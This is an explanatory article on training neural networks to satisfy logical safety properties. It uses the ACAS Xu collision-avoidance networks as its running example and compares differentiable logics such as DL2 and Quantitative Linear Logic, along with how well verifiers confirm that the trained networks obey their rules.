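# Training neural networks to satisfy logical safety properties: what is guaranteed and what stays uncertain

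## What would it mean to train a network to be safe by design?

Property-driven training is a family of methods for training a neural network to obey a stated rule as well as fit examples. The rule is a logical formula about the network's inputs and outputs, for instance that a collision-avoidance network must order a turn whenever another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Engineers want such rules to hold for every input the network could receive in an aircraft, a car or a medical device, but ordinary training on examples gives no assurance of that. Researchers in formal verification write programs that try to prove that a finished network satisfies a rule, while property-driven training uses the rule during training. The aim is safety by design, meaning that a component satisfies its rule because of how engineers built it. However, learning algorithms search only approximately, so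 they can still produce a network that breaks the rule.

### Networks, losses and safety properties

A neural network is a function $f_w$ that turns one list of numbers, $x$, into another. It does so in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The symbol $w$ stands for all the weights and constants, which can be adjusted to change the function.

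Training is the search for a good $w$. The developer chooses a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the network's output on an example moves away from the desired output $y$. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes $w$ in small steps that lower the average loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\mathcal{L}(x,y;f_w)]$$

A safety property has a different shape. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it as

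$$\forall x.\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

or in words: for every input $x$, if $P(x)$ holds, then $Q(f(x))$ holds. The precondition $P$ picks out the inputs to which the rule applies, and the postcondition $Q$ states what the output must look like there. An input that satisfies $P$ and whose output violates $Q$ is a counterexample, and a single one makes the property false.

Much of the literature deals with local robustness, where $P$ covers a small neighbourhood of one data point, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a tiny amount per pixel. A global property covers a fixed region of the input space, regardless of the data in it. Global properties are usually the right choice for controllers, because a controller's inputs are speeds, distances and angles, and engineers can specify the values at which danger begins.

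### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed in advance the expected penalty for each advisory on a grid of encounters and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues tested a new verifier on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), and most later work on verification has used the networks too.

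Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Five are inputs to a network: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ at which it appears, its heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, and the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$. The other two, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, determine which network to run. There is one network for each combination of nine times and five previous advisories, 45 in total, and each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

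Each network returns five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so a high score for "clear of conflict" makes the system less likely to issue it.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

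$$\forall x.\;\; 1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \;\wedge\; -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06 \;\wedge\; \psi \ge 3.10 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$
$$\rightarrow\;\; y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})$$

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The precondition describes a nearly head-on encounter at high speed. The postcondition requires some turn to score lower than "clear of conflict", so the system must order a turn, but any of the four turns will do. Flinkow and colleagues observe that this is typical of controllers, because engineers want to forbid an unsafe action without specifying which safe action to take.

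| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | proof on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 36 | proof on 1, counterexample on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proof on all |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proof on all |
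| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

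### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A safety property must hold at every point in a region of inputs, but the loss is only an average over examples, and the region can be tiny. Property 3 covers 300 feet out of a range of about 60,000, a few degrees of angle, and the upper fifth of each speed range, which together make up about one part in 40 million of the input space. A network could fail everywhere in that region, and its average loss over evenly spread examples would barely change.

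ACAS Xu shows the effect on a larger scale. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the original table. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states where it calls for a turn. If, for example, nine states in ten needed no turn, the network that agreed most often on those states would match the table on about 95 percent of all states but disagree on two in five of the states that need a turn.

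Not every departure from the table is a hazard, since even "weak left" in place of "strong left" counts as a departure. These percentages also do not test the ten properties. In their 2017 results, Katz and colleagues found that properties 3 and 4 held on every network they checked, although the developers had trained those networks only to imitate the table. Training on data can therefore produce a network that satisfies a property, but the accuracy figure does not measure whether it does. Flinkow and colleagues report that networks frequently fail to learn such properties from data alone.

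### Checking a network and building one

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes purely data-driven learning as "agnostic to verification properties", so verification usually comes after training. By then the weights are fixed, and the verifier searches over inputs.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give both tasks a common form. They use a satisfaction function $s$, which is zero or positive exactly when an output meets the postcondition. For property 3 one can take the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four (which treats a tie as acceptable). Checking a network means finding the smallest value of $s(f_w(x))$ over all inputs that satisfy $P$. If the minimum is not negative, the property holds. Building a network means searching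 over the weights instead:

$$\text{minimise } J(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(f_w(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \text{ with } P(x)$$

Here $J$ measures how badly the network does its ordinary job. Boetius and colleagues state the problem for repairing an existing network, but training from scratch has the same form. Solving it is much harder than checking whether a network satisfies the properties, because there is one constraint for each of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and each change of the weights can break constraints that held before. The term $J$ matters because a network that always gives "strong left" the lowest score satisfies property 3 but is useless. Such a network also violates property 6.

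A failed check also gives the developer little guidance on how to fix the network. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine as a tedious alternation between verifying the network and modifying it until a version is safe. Property-driven training, which *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) defines as training networks "directly on a specification", replaces this trial and error with a search for a network that satisfies the specification. Most versions use a differentiable logic, which translates formulas into numerical terms that gradient descent can reduce, and add these terms to the ordinary loss.

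### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, safety by design runs as follows.

1. The formula captures what safety requires of the component.
2. Training yields a network that satisfies the formula. (This is the premise that imperfect learning threatens.)
3. The deployed system behaves like that network.
4. Therefore the component is safe.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so any doubt has to attach to one of them.

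Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and no training method can establish it. Property 3 shows how little one formula may capture. At the speeds in its precondition, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. At a distance of 1,800 feet, they are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn begun there shifts the turning aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. To avoid a near mid-air collision, which means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet, the turn has to start much earlier, at distances that property 3 does not cover.

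Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the whole loop of network, aircraft and intruder. They made assumptions that favor the system, namely perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Their method still usually took less than a minute to find encounters in which the networks steer the aircraft into a near mid-air collision. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. Formulas about a single run of a network cannot rule this out, because they don't include the aircraft's motion or the next advisory.

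Experts can also disagree about whether violating a formula is unsafe. Katz and colleagues found that property 2 failed on 35 networks, but reported that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues treated violations of the same property as unsafe behaviour in need of repair.

Premise 3 fails when the running program differs from the mathematical object. For example, a verifier may use exact arithmetic while the aircraft's computer rounds. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists this gap among the limits of verification.

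Premises 1 and 3 apply to any software, and premise 2 does too in a milder form, since programmers make mistakes. But a programmer writes each instruction for a reason that a colleague can inspect, and nobody chooses a network's weights that way.

This difficulty is central to Rueß and Burton's account. Their running example is automatic emergency braking, where a perception network feeds a conventional controller. Given a set $S$ of safe states, they work backwards through the controller to find which perceptions would let the controller keep the car inside $S$, and they make that set the network's postcondition. Deriving the formula from the requirement on the whole car is a principled way to support premise 1. If the network trained to satisfy this formula were "correct", the training would provide a method for safety by design, but they add that uncertainty remains "due to the incorrectness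 of underlying learning algorithms".

Later they ask whether engineers can design, from scratch, a learned component that provably satisfies a given formal specification, a problem they call property-driven synthesis. They do not answer the question, but they list what an answer would involve, including a suitable training set, an initial structure for the network and well-chosen training settings, and say that all of these need progress. The essay proposes a research programme, which they acknowledge is speculative at times, and reports no experiments.

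Rueß and Burton list "behavioral uncertainty" among many uncertainties about AI systems, along with those from noisy sensors and unforeseen surroundings. They trace it to "the approximate nature of heuristic learning algorithms". Training relies on a partly random search, which can end at weights that give wrong outputs even on the training examples. How the network will treat inputs between and beyond those examples is largely unpredictable. The logical loss does not remove this uncertainty. The loss they describe is zero at an input only if the input satisfies the formula, but gradient descent may stop above zero, and it evaluates the loss at only finitely many inputs.

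However, we can get around premise 2 as stated by training the network first and then proving that it satisfies the property. A trained network is a deterministic function, so the same input always gives the same output. The uncertainty is about which function training produced, and more information can reduce it. If a sound verifier proves the formula for the finished network, the formula holds, however imperfect the training was. Imperfect learning therefore means that training alone doesn't guarantee the property, but a proof afterwards still can. Property-driven training is useful here because it produces networks for which the proof succeeds.

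### Four strengths of claim

Authors call a network "safe" on very different grounds, and four of them need separate names.

In the weakest sense, a network is safe by design if its training encouraged the safety property. An early example is *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018), which added first-order safety rules to the training of a steering network for a simulated car. One rule required the car to steer back towards the middle when it came close to the edge of the road. Giving the rules more weight lowered a "danger" score, the sum of violations over recorded driving. Too much weight worsened the results. The reduction in violations is useful, but the experiment does not show that none remain. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues point out that DL2, a later method that builds logical constraints into training, also gives no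 formal guarantee that the resulting network satisfies them.

A tested property is one for which people have looked for violations. Before the work on verification, engineers tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that it had no faults. Bak and Tran later measured how easily such testing can miss faults. They ran 1.5 million random simulations a hundred times, using encounters in which the vertical gap between the aircraft was closing. The hundred runs produced about seven collisions in total, so a developer who made only one run would most likely have seen none. In those collisions, the aircraft using ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 feet per second. By reasoning backwards from collisions, Bak and Tran found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

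A property proved for a region has no counterexample there, provided the verifier is sound. Katz and colleagues established this for property 3 on 42 networks. The proof covers only inputs that meet the property's precondition, so it does not cover an intruder at 1,801 feet. Proving property 1 took about four and a half days of computing on the 41 networks where they succeeded. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still use the ten properties as a benchmark, now with a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

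The strongest claim is that the component cannot violate the property, whatever its weights. Some researchers add a final layer that corrects any forbidden output. For collision avoidance, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, pair a network with a small table of corrections. They compare the network with the full lookup table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the stored corrections first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. In their best designs, for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu, the network alone is right on at least 97 percent of the points, and the combination is right on all of them. A worse network would need more corrections, but the system would be just as correct, so premise 2 no longer depends on how well the learning went. The guarantee holds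 at the grid points and does not by itself extend to the encounters between them. The method also requires a trusted answer for every point. The original table provides these answers for collision avoidance, but a network that interprets camera images has no such table.

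## How is a logical rule turned into a training loss?

A differentiable logic turns a rule into a training loss by giving each formula a value on a continuous scale. A network that breaks the rule badly then gets a higher loss than one that barely breaks it, so gradient descent can reduce the violation in small steps. Using only the values true and false wouldn't work, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the truth value, which leaves no gradient to follow.

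### The objective and its two searches

Property-driven training adds this logical loss to the ordinary prediction loss:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;f_w) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x' \in B}\, [\![Q]\!]\big(f_w(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition $P$, $[\![Q]\!]$ is the logical loss of the postcondition, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rule relative to the data. The objective takes the maximum because if the worst input in $B$ obeys the rule, all of them do. For local robustness, $B$ is a small cube around each training example. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of training. For a global property, $B$ is the same region for every training example. Flinkow and colleagues added this case in their 2025 framework.

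Computing the maximum exactly would amount to verifying the network at every training step, so training alternates between two approximate searches. This scheme goes back to *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which describes it as a game between an optimiser that proposes weights and an adversary that finds counterexamples.

The adversary moves first. It holds the weights fixed, starts from some input $x'$ in $B$, and repeats the step

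$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_B\Big(x' + \alpha\, \nabla_{x'}\, [\![Q]\!]\big(f_w(x')\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the logical loss rises fastest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{proj}_B$ moves any point that has left $B$ back to the nearest point inside. This method is called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss. The optimiser then holds $x'$ fixed and changes the weights to reduce both the prediction loss and the logical loss at $x'$. For images of handwritten digits, the QLL experiments used 20 adversary steps with two restarts, so each weight update takes many times more computation than in ordinary training.

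The adversary can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere in $B$. The value it returns is never above the true maximum and may be well below it. A low logical loss at the end of training can therefore mean either that the network obeys the rule or that the search missed inputs where the network breaks it.

Choosing $\lambda$ is awkward because each logic has its own scale, so the same weight can be strong in one and negligible in another. In their QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues recompute it during training:

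$$\lambda = 0.5\,\frac{\lVert \nabla_w \mathcal{L} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_w [\![Q]\!] \rVert}$$

The logical loss then always pulls on the weights half as hard as the prediction loss, whichever logic produced it.

### How a precondition becomes a box

Fischer and colleagues take out the conditions that describe a simple region and enforce them by projection. Inside the region $P$ is true, so the implication holds exactly when $Q$ does, and only $Q$ needs a numerical translation. If the whole formula were translated into a single number, the adversary would have to satisfy $P$ and violate $Q$ at the same time. Fischer and colleagues found such losses hard to minimise, because the two terms differ in magnitude and the search works greedily on one of them. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, one term would be in feet and the other in differences between advisory scores.

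The 2025 framework has a rule for each part of a precondition. A condition $l \le x_i \le u$ becomes a box limited to that interval in input $i$ and covering the default range of every other input. "And" becomes the intersection of two boxes, "or" their union, and "not" the complement. For property 3, the five conditions intersect in a box that is 300 feet long in distance and 0.12 radians wide in angle. The property sets no upper limit on the heading, so the default limit of $\pi$ applies, about 0.04 radians above the lower bound of 3.10. Projection onto a box takes little compute because it only clips each input to its interval. If a step moves the intruder to 1,830 feet, the projection puts it back at 1,800.

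The bounds of a box have to be constants, so no box can describe a condition that compares two inputs, such as "the intruder is faster than one's own aircraft." A union of boxes is usually not a box, but a developer can run the search in each box separately.

### Scales for the postcondition

A postcondition consists of comparisons between outputs, joined by "and" and "or". A differentiable logic needs a numerical version of each.

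DL2 (short for "deep learning with differentiable logic") uses penalties of 0 or more, where 0 means true. The penalty for "$a$ is at least $b$" is the shortfall, $\max(b-a,\,0)$. "And" adds the penalties of its two parts, so the result is zero only if both are zero. "Or" multiplies them, so the result is zero if either is zero. A table in the 2025 framework paper swaps the two operations, with a product for "and". That must be a mistake, since one satisfied part would then make a whole conjunction true. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) and the QLL paper both give the sum for "and", as the original does.

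DL2 has no operation for "not". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes this to DL2's scale, which runs from 0 to infinity. DL2 instead rewrites the formula until no "not" remains. "Not ($a \le b$)" becomes "$b < a$", and "if $A$ then $B$" becomes "not $A$, or $B$", where the "not" is then rewritten too.

Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Training raises the rule's degree of truth, for example by minimising one minus that degree. In Gödel logic, "and" is the smaller of the two degrees and "or" the larger. Product logic multiplies the degrees $u$ and $v$ for "and" and uses $u+v-uv$ for "or", as if they were probabilities of independent events. The QLL paper translates comparisons in these logics as implications, so "$a$ is at least $b$" has degree 1 if it is true, and otherwise $a$ in Gödel logic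 and $a/b$ in product logic. All outputs must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Control engineers use signal temporal logic to describe how robots and vehicles should behave over time. Its traditional measure of satisfaction is a margin, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when it fails. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over a stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the largest. For a rule that two aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart, the margin is therefore their distance at closest approach minus 500 feet. Training minimizes the loss, so the margin's sign has to be flipped before it can be used as one.

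Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, dates from 2026. Its scale runs from minus infinity (true) to plus infinity (false), and "$a$ is at least $b$" has the value $b-a$, without clipping at zero. For two parts with values $u$ and $v$,

$$u \text{ and } v = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{pu}+e^{pv}\big), \qquad u \text{ or } v = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{-pu}+e^{-pv}\big)$$

As the hardness parameter $p$ grows, "and" approaches the larger (worse) of the two values, while "or" approaches the smaller. Both are smooth at finite $p$. The logical loss is meant to be the same kind of quantity as cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers, so that adding the two makes sense.

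### One rule in five logics

Suppose the rule is "$a$ is at least $b$ and at least $c$", and the network outputs $a=1$, $b=1.5$ and $c=0.2$. The first condition fails by 0.5, and the second holds by a margin of 0.8. Halving the three outputs brings them into the range $[0,1]$ that fuzzy logics use.

| Logic | "$a$ is at least $b$" | "$u$ and $v$" | Value of the rule | Pull on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
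| DL2 | $\max(b-a,0)$ | $u+v$ | 0.5 (0 is true) | none |
| Gödel | 1 if true, otherwise $a$ | $\min(u,v)$ | 0.5 (1 is true) | none |
| Product | 1 if true, otherwise $a/b$ | $uv$ | 0.67 (1 is true) | none |
| Signal temporal, traditional | $a-b$ | $\min(u,v)$ | −0.5 (0 or more is true) | none |
| QLL, $p=1$ | $b-a$ | $\log(e^u+e^v)$ | 0.74 (lower is truer) | downwards |

In DL2, the failed half adds 0.5 to the loss and the other half adds nothing. A gradient step raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, and doesn't change $c$. In Gödel logic, the degree of the failed half is $a$, so a step raises $a$ but doesn't lower $b$.

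In QLL at $p=1$, the halves have the values 0.5 and −0.8, and the rule has the value $\log(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.74$. The gradient splits between them in proportion to $e^{0.5}$ and $e^{-0.8}$, with weights of about 0.79 and 0.21. A step lowers $b$ a lot and $c$ a little, so the half that already holds also gains some margin. At $p=5$, the value is about 0.50 and the weights are 0.998 and 0.002. Increasing the hardness $p$ brings the value closer to the actual violation but leaves the satisfied half with almost no influence on the gradient.

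The difference also matters for the adversary. Suppose $b$ were 0.5, so that the whole rule held. The DL2 loss would be zero and would stay zero under small changes, so an adversary trying to raise it would have no slope to follow. The original DL2 algorithm avoids this by minimising the loss of the negated rule, "$b$ or $c$ exceeds $a$". That loss is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and has a slope. But it reaches zero as soon as the adversary finds any violation, so the search stops at the first counterexample instead of continuing to the worst one. QLL does not need to negate the rule, because its values keep changing on both sides of the threshold, and its designers count this among its main advantages.

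Rules containing "or" have a different problem, because DL2 multiplies the losses of the alternatives. Property 3 requires at least one of four turns to score below "clear of conflict". If all four score 0.1 above it, the DL2 loss is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, and the gradient with respect to each score is only 0.001. If all four score 10 above it, the loss is 10,000. The gradient therefore depends heavily on the units of the scores, and it nearly vanishes when the network is close to obeying the rule. Recomputing $\lambda$ corrects the overall strength, but not the balance between such a rule and others in the same formula.

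### Shadow-lifting and what it rules out

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), Varnai and Dimarogonas used the term "shadowing" for the way "and" can hide progress on one of its parts. If "and" takes the minimum of several equal margins, improving only one leaves the result unchanged, so this partial progress does not change the loss. They call a version of "and" shadow-lifting if raising any one margin raises the result whenever all the margins are equal and nonzero. In the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues set the stronger requirement that raising any part always raises the result.

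It also seems natural for "and" to be idempotent, so that "$A$ and $A$" has the same value as "$A$", and associative, so that where the brackets go makes no difference. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed in a short remark that no version of "and" can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting. Later papers call this result a no-go theorem.

The argument uses two lists of three margins, $(1,\,1,\,1+\varepsilon)$ and $(1,\,1+\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. If brackets do not matter, we can combine the two equal margins in each list first. If "and" is also idempotent, each equal pair merges into a single copy, so both lists reduce to $(1,\,1+\varepsilon)$ and must have the same value. But shadow-lifting requires the second list to have a higher value, because its middle margin is larger. For a smooth, idempotent "and" that treats its parts alike, the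 gradient with respect to each of three equal parts is exactly one third, so the two values would have to be about $1+\varepsilon/3$ and $1+2\varepsilon/3$.

Every logic above lacks one of the three properties. Gödel logic and the traditional temporal measure lack shadow-lifting. DL2's sum, the product and QLL lack idempotence, so writing the same requirement twice changes its weight. In DL2, repeating a requirement violated by 0.5 raises the loss to 1.0. In QLL, the repetition adds $\log(2)/p$ (0.69 at $p=1$ and 0.14 at $p=5$), whatever the size of the violation. DL2's sum is shadow-lifting, since a change in either penalty changes the total by the same amount. The gradient for $c$ disappears before the sum, when the comparison clips the satisfied half to zero.

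Varnai and Dimarogonas chose to give up associativity. Their replacement for the minimum is a weighted average that leans towards the worst part. When the smallest margin $\rho_{\min}$ is negative, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_{\min}\, e^{\tilde\rho_i}\, e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}}, \qquad \tilde\rho_i = \frac{\rho_i-\rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\min}}$$

where $\nu$ plays the part of hardness. This satisfies their definition, but the definition covers only the case of equal margins. In the worked example the margins are −0.5 and 0.8. With $\nu=1$ the formula gives about −0.47, and raising the satisfied margin slightly *lowers* the result, by about 0.05 per unit. A gradient step would therefore push $c$ up, towards a violation. The QLL paper likewise finds that the gradients of this measure deviate quite strongly from those of the exact maximum or minimum. A nonzero gradient for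 every part is not enough if it can have the wrong sign.

Some versions of "and" have zero gradient over a whole region of inputs. Fischer and colleagues give the example of probabilistic soft logic, in which "and" is $\max(u+v-1,\,0)$ for degrees of truth $u$ and $v$. At $u=v=0.2$ the value is zero, and it stays zero when either degree changes a little, so gradient descent cannot leave a point where both parts are mostly false. At the same point, DL2 gives the requirement that both degrees equal 1 a penalty of $0.8+0.8=1.6$, which has a slope of $-1$ in each degree. How much these differences matter in trained networks has to be tested by experiment.

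### What a low loss proves

A theorem about DL2 guarantees that, at a given input and for given weights, the loss is zero if and only if the formula is true. Even a loss of 0.001 therefore means that the network violates the rule at that input, if only slightly. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* argues that the theorem is of little use, because the loss in practice is never exactly zero and because the theorem does not explain why lowering the loss should help. The first objection is fair for the total over a training set, but at a single input DL2 often does give exactly zero, since it sets the loss of every satisfied comparison to zero. Even so, zero loss at the inputs the adversary tried does not prove that the network satisfies the rule in the rest of the region.

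QLL's soundness theorem allows more values to count as true. A formula is true exactly when its value at infinite hardness is zero or less. However, the theorem applies at infinite hardness, where "and" is the maximum and "or" is the minimum, while training uses finite hardness to get smooth gradients.

At finite hardness, the threshold between satisfying and violating a rule moves away from zero. If a rule requires at least one of two conditions and the network misses each by 0.1, the rule is false, but at $p=1$ its value is $-\log(2e^{-0.1}) \approx -0.59$, which wrongly indicates that it is comfortably satisfied. "And" has the opposite error. Two requirements that both hold by 0.1 give $+0.59$, which wrongly indicates a violation. This second error is harmless for safety, but it can make training work on a rule that the network already obeys.

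Better design could not remove this error altogether, as part of another proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas shows. If a smooth "and" has its threshold in exactly the right place, then whenever one part is on the threshold and the other holds, the result must also be on the threshold, however large the second part's margin is. Changing that margin therefore doesn't change the result, so the slope with respect to it is zero. The same reasoning applies with the parts swapped, so both gradients vanish where both parts are on the threshold. QLL's gradients never vanish at finite hardness, so its threshold cannot be exact.

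For a single "or" with $n$ alternatives, the QLL value lies below the true minimum by at most $\log(n)/p$, so at least one alternative holds whenever the value is at or below $-\log(n)/p$. For the four turns of property 3, this threshold is −1.39 at $p=1$ and −0.28 at $p=5$. One can also train at finite hardness and then recompute the value at infinite hardness for any input of interest. Either way, the conclusion covers only that input. Practitioners would like a bound that turns a low final loss into a guarantee for the region, because evaluating a loss takes far less computation than running a verifier. Flinkow and colleagues state in their QLL paper that they have no rigorous bound linking the loss to satisfaction of the exact rule. Losses that do carry such a guarantee use computed bounds for the whole region instead of a search.

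### The adequacy theorem of 2026

To address the gap between loss and truth, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* argues that satisfaction should vary continuously, as the loss does. It defines the degree to which a network satisfies a formula at an input as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so a loss of 0 corresponds to degree 1, and a higher loss to a lower degree.

The degree of satisfaction, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, can be interpreted in terms of proofs. The axioms are the network's outputs at the input and the correct label, and each axiom has a number. Fixed rules combine the numbers of a proof's axioms into the proof's validity. The provability of a formula is the highest validity that any of its proofs can reach. The adequacy theorem states that the degree of satisfaction equals this provability at every hardness.

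This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, whereas DL2's theorem gives one only to zero. When training lowers the loss at an input, the rule becomes more provable there by a definite amount. In the worked example, a loss of 0.74 corresponds to a provability of about 0.48.

The theorem also explains the misleading −0.59. Each alternative that fails by 0.1 has degree $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. At $p=1$, the validity of a proof of "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of the validities of a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$, so two such alternatives reach 1.81, which exceeds the value of 1 that marks success at infinite hardness. At infinite hardness, "or" takes the larger of the two values, and 0.90 falls short of 1. The theorem holds in both cases because it equates the loss with graded provability, not ordinary truth. The paper also derives a yes-or-no version in which any provability above zero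 counts as satisfaction. Every finite loss passes that test, however large, so the test cannot distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one.

The theorem covers only propositional formulas, which are finite combinations of statements about the outputs at one fixed input. It applies to "the correct label scores at least as high as each of the ten labels", which joins ten statements with "and", but not to a rule that begins "for every image within this distance", which ranges over infinitely many images. During training, the adversary's search takes the place of this "for every" quantifier. The search happens outside the logic, and the theorem does not depend on how well it works. A planned extension would add quantifiers as integrals, with their own hardness. If quantifiers are understood this way, the training objective already contains a soft "for all", the average over the data, and a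 hard one, the maximum over the region.

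## Do networks trained on a rule obey it?

Networks trained on a rule obey it more often than networks trained only on data, but in most experiments they still break it near a large share of the test inputs. These violations are easy to miss because researchers usually measure success with the same kind of search they use in training. A verifier is more reliable, and the broadest study to use one is Flinkow and colleagues' May 2026 QLL paper.

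### The 2026 comparison of logics

The team trained small image classifiers on three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes and shoes, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The team made the third dataset for the experiments, using 340 photographs of dice with three faces visible in each. They compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and Varnai and Dimarogonas's smooth version of signal temporal logic. They also trained a baseline network on the data alone. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, and the figures below are mean percentages with standard deviations.

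Each rule covers a small neighbourhood of an image, in which every pixel may change by up to a given radius (with black as 0 and white as 1). An adversarial search looks for a counterexample there. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex, then has 30 seconds per image to prove the rule or find a counterexample. Otherwise, the image counts as undecided. Verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for all the training, so the team verified only a random subset of the test images.

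The most demanding rule for MNIST requires the correct digit to keep the highest score at radius 0.2. The table gives the results, with QLL and the temporal logic both set to hardness 5.

| Trained with | Clean accuracy | No violation found, own loss | No violation found, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6 ± 0.4 | not applicable | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
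| Gödel | 97.5 ± 0.4 | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Signal temporal | 97.7 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| QLL | 96.1 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

For the Gödel-trained networks, the search found no violation near 94.7 percent of the images. Marabou found counterexamples near 99.6 percent of them, left 0.4 percent undecided, and proved the rule for none. A developer who relied on the search would have thought these networks robust, although they were about as fragile as the baseline. The other three fuzzy logics gave much the same result.

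QLL did far better but lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy. If the verified subset is typical, QLL's true success rate is between the 46 percent that Marabou proved and the 68 percent for which the search found no violation. For DL2 the corresponding range is 10 to 23 percent. DL2's results also varied widely between runs. Its five runs had a mean of 10.4 percent and a standard deviation of 21.6, which is possible only if one run reached nearly 50 percent and the other four stayed close to zero.

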